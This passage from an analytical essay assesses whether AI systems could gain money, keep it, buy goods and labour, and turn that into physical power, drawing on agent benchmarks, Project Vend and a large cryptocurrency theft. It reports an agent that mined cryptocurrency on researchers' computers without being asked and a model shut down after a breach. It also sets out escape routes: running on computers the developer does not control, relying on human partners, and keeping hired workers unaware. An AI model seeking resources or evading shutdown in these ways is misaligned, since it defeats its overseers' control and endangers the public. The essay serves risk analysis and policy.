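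An agent that can do two-fifths of such projects would not necessarily earn two-fifths of the money. In the original test, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of their value, because it completed cheaper ones. The index also uses briefs that clients have already written, so it does not test whether an agent can find clients, win their trust or collect payment.

Competition would reduce the earnings further, because any AI system that tried to get rich by freelancing would have to compete with millions of copies of itself. Suppose a client pays $200 for a logo that an agent can draw for $4 worth of computing. The agent makes $196 only until most clients learn that they can hire the same model themselves. The price might then fall to $5, and the profit to $1. Competition would reduce the proceeds of theft less, although AI systems would soon use up the easy targets.

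Running a business takes more than completing projects. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and set prices, but it lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, but people could still talk them into bad deals, a weakness that would leave an agent poorly prepared to deal with criminals.

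In December 2025, Anthropic published *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, which tested AI models on copies of cryptocurrency programs that thieves had robbed. The models took $4.6 million in simulated funds from programs robbed too recently for the thefts to be in their training data. They took only $3,694 from 2,849 newer programs with no known flaws, and one of the models used $3,476 worth of computing to do it. Those models are now a year old, and their successors are far better at hacking, so the profit would probably be larger today.

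In all these tests, people had asked the agents to make money. The closest case to an agent seeking money unprompted is in *Let It Flow* (2025), in which researchers at Alibaba reported that an agent in training had used their computers to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. They found out because its activity set off security alerts, and they did not report any plan by the agent to spend the proceeds.

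Carlsmith's argument would explain why a more capable system might have such a plan. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire it, and money is an especially flexible kind of power. In 2021 he estimated about a 5% chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised this to more than 10%.

### Keeping control of the money

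Banks ask customers to prove who they are, and an AI system has no legal identity. Any bank account it uses therefore belongs to a person or company that can close it or spend the money. Banks at both ends of a large payment also have to look for suspicious transfers. Brian Peretti, a former chief technology officer at the US Treasury, told Claims Journal that he did not know how anyone could move $6 billion out of a bank, but that "on the blockchain it's a lot easier".

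Even there, thieves lose a lot. After the Binance theft, stablecoin issuers and the council that oversees the Arbitrum network froze nearly $2.7 billion. TRM Labs found that the hackers still held $2.4 billion in currencies that have no issuer and so could not be frozen in the same way. Investigators can keep watching that money, but this doesn't recover it.

An AI system that stole money would also be less able than a human thief to wait years for the police to lose interest. It can use the money only while it is running on somebody's computers, and it could be shut down, as OpenAI's research model was after the Hugging Face breach. If only the model can access the money, nobody can use it once the model stops. A system could avoid this by running on computers that its developer does not control, which for the most capable models still means data centres, or by having a human partner who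 could also keep the money.

### Buying goods and paying people

Agents have already paid people to do physical work. In *Project Vend*, Claude could hire Andon Labs' staff by the hour to restock the shelves. In 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff. But Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employed the workers, so a human company guaranteed their pay and was legally responsible. The experiment is good evidence that people will take instructions from an AI, but much weaker evidence that an AI could employ them without a company behind it.

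Anyone with money and an address can easily buy most goods, but dangerous goods tend to be harder to get. Suppliers of some materials and equipment need licences, ask what the buyer intends to do with them, or sell only to known institutions. North Korea's trade in copper and military equipment shows that a determined buyer can get round international sanctions, but it also has diplomats, ships and friendly governments.

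Money and loyal helpers do not guarantee success. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists among its members in the early 1990s. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than it had hoped. The cult's failures are only partly reassuring, because its biggest problem was a lack of expertise, which a capable AI system might be able to supply.

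How much money an AI system would need depends on its goal. Ten million dollars would pay 100 people $50,000 a year for two years, which could be enough to do serious damage but far too little for the system to operate without human help. A modern chip factory costs more than $20 billion, over three times what the hackers took from Binance, and depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers. Causing physical harm is therefore much cheaper than becoming independent of people, and a system that still needed power stations and chip factories run by people would have a reason to limit the damage it did.

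Anyone who helps with a scheme could become a witness against it. Even North Korea needs local people abroad. It uses false identities to place workers in technology jobs at foreign companies, with the workers living in China and about 40 other countries. In *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*, Greig (2026) reports that Argentina froze assets connected with a woman accused of laundering the workers' earnings, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger suspected of helping them.

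Suppose an AI system employs 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports anything is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the work looks so ordinary that each person has only a 0.5% chance, that rises to about 78%. The percentages are invented, but secrecy depends on how ordinary each job looks to the person doing it. A driver who delivers a sealed box learns very little, but someone has to assemble the contents, and that person may become suspicious.

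### Whether a large transfer would be a warning

The Binance theft was noticed almost at once. Secret Service investigators identified and froze some of the stolen funds within minutes, according to the US Department of Justice, and the FBI publicly blamed North Korea within days. But Binance suspects that the hackers' operation began as early as June, which would mean the preparations went unnoticed for months.

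If an AI system had carried out the same theft for itself, investigators would have seen the same transfers and probably suspected North Korea, a sensible first guess for any large cryptocurrency theft in 2026. They might have found the truth only later, as happened with the Hugging Face breach. A large transfer is therefore a good sign of theft, but it does little to show whether an AI was responsible.

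The public may not feel much of the loss, either. Lee reports that Binance had replaced about 90% of the stolen amount within days and planned to resume customer withdrawals by November 1, so the largest theft in the industry's history caused nothing like the petrol queues of 2021.

Money that an AI agent earned honestly, for example by quietly building up a freelance business, would raise no alarm. The account would be in a person's or a company's name, so payments to it would look like payments to any other small firm. Governments could require anyone who lets an agent hold or spend money to register as responsible for that agent. The rule would do little against thieves, but it would make an agent with no registered owner unusual and give banks something definite to look for.

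### Which steps have happened

| Step | People who misuse AI | AI companies | AI systems acting for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain money | Shown, though nobody has measured AI's share | Shown, lawfully | Plausible: agents can do paid work, and one mined cryptocurrency unasked |
| Keep control of it | Shown: hackers kept more than half of the Binance money | Shown | Conjecture |
| Buy goods or labour | Shown: military equipment and copper | Shown: data centres, chips and robotics | Plausible: agents have hired people, using a company's money and legal identity |
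| Direct the result | Shown, for a state that already had factories and an army | Shown | Plausible for a shop, conjecture for anything dangerous |

The pessimists are right that digital theft can pay for physical force, and can keep doing so for years after the warnings begin. They have not shown that an AI system could do the same alone. The hardest things for it to get would be a legal identity, a safe place for its money and people it could trust. A willing human partner or an inattentive company could provide all three, so an AI system acting through one of them is a more immediate risk than one with a secret fortune. Even a single case of an agent keeping money out of its developer's reach, and spending it after the developer had tried to shut it down, would be a reason to reconsider this assessment.
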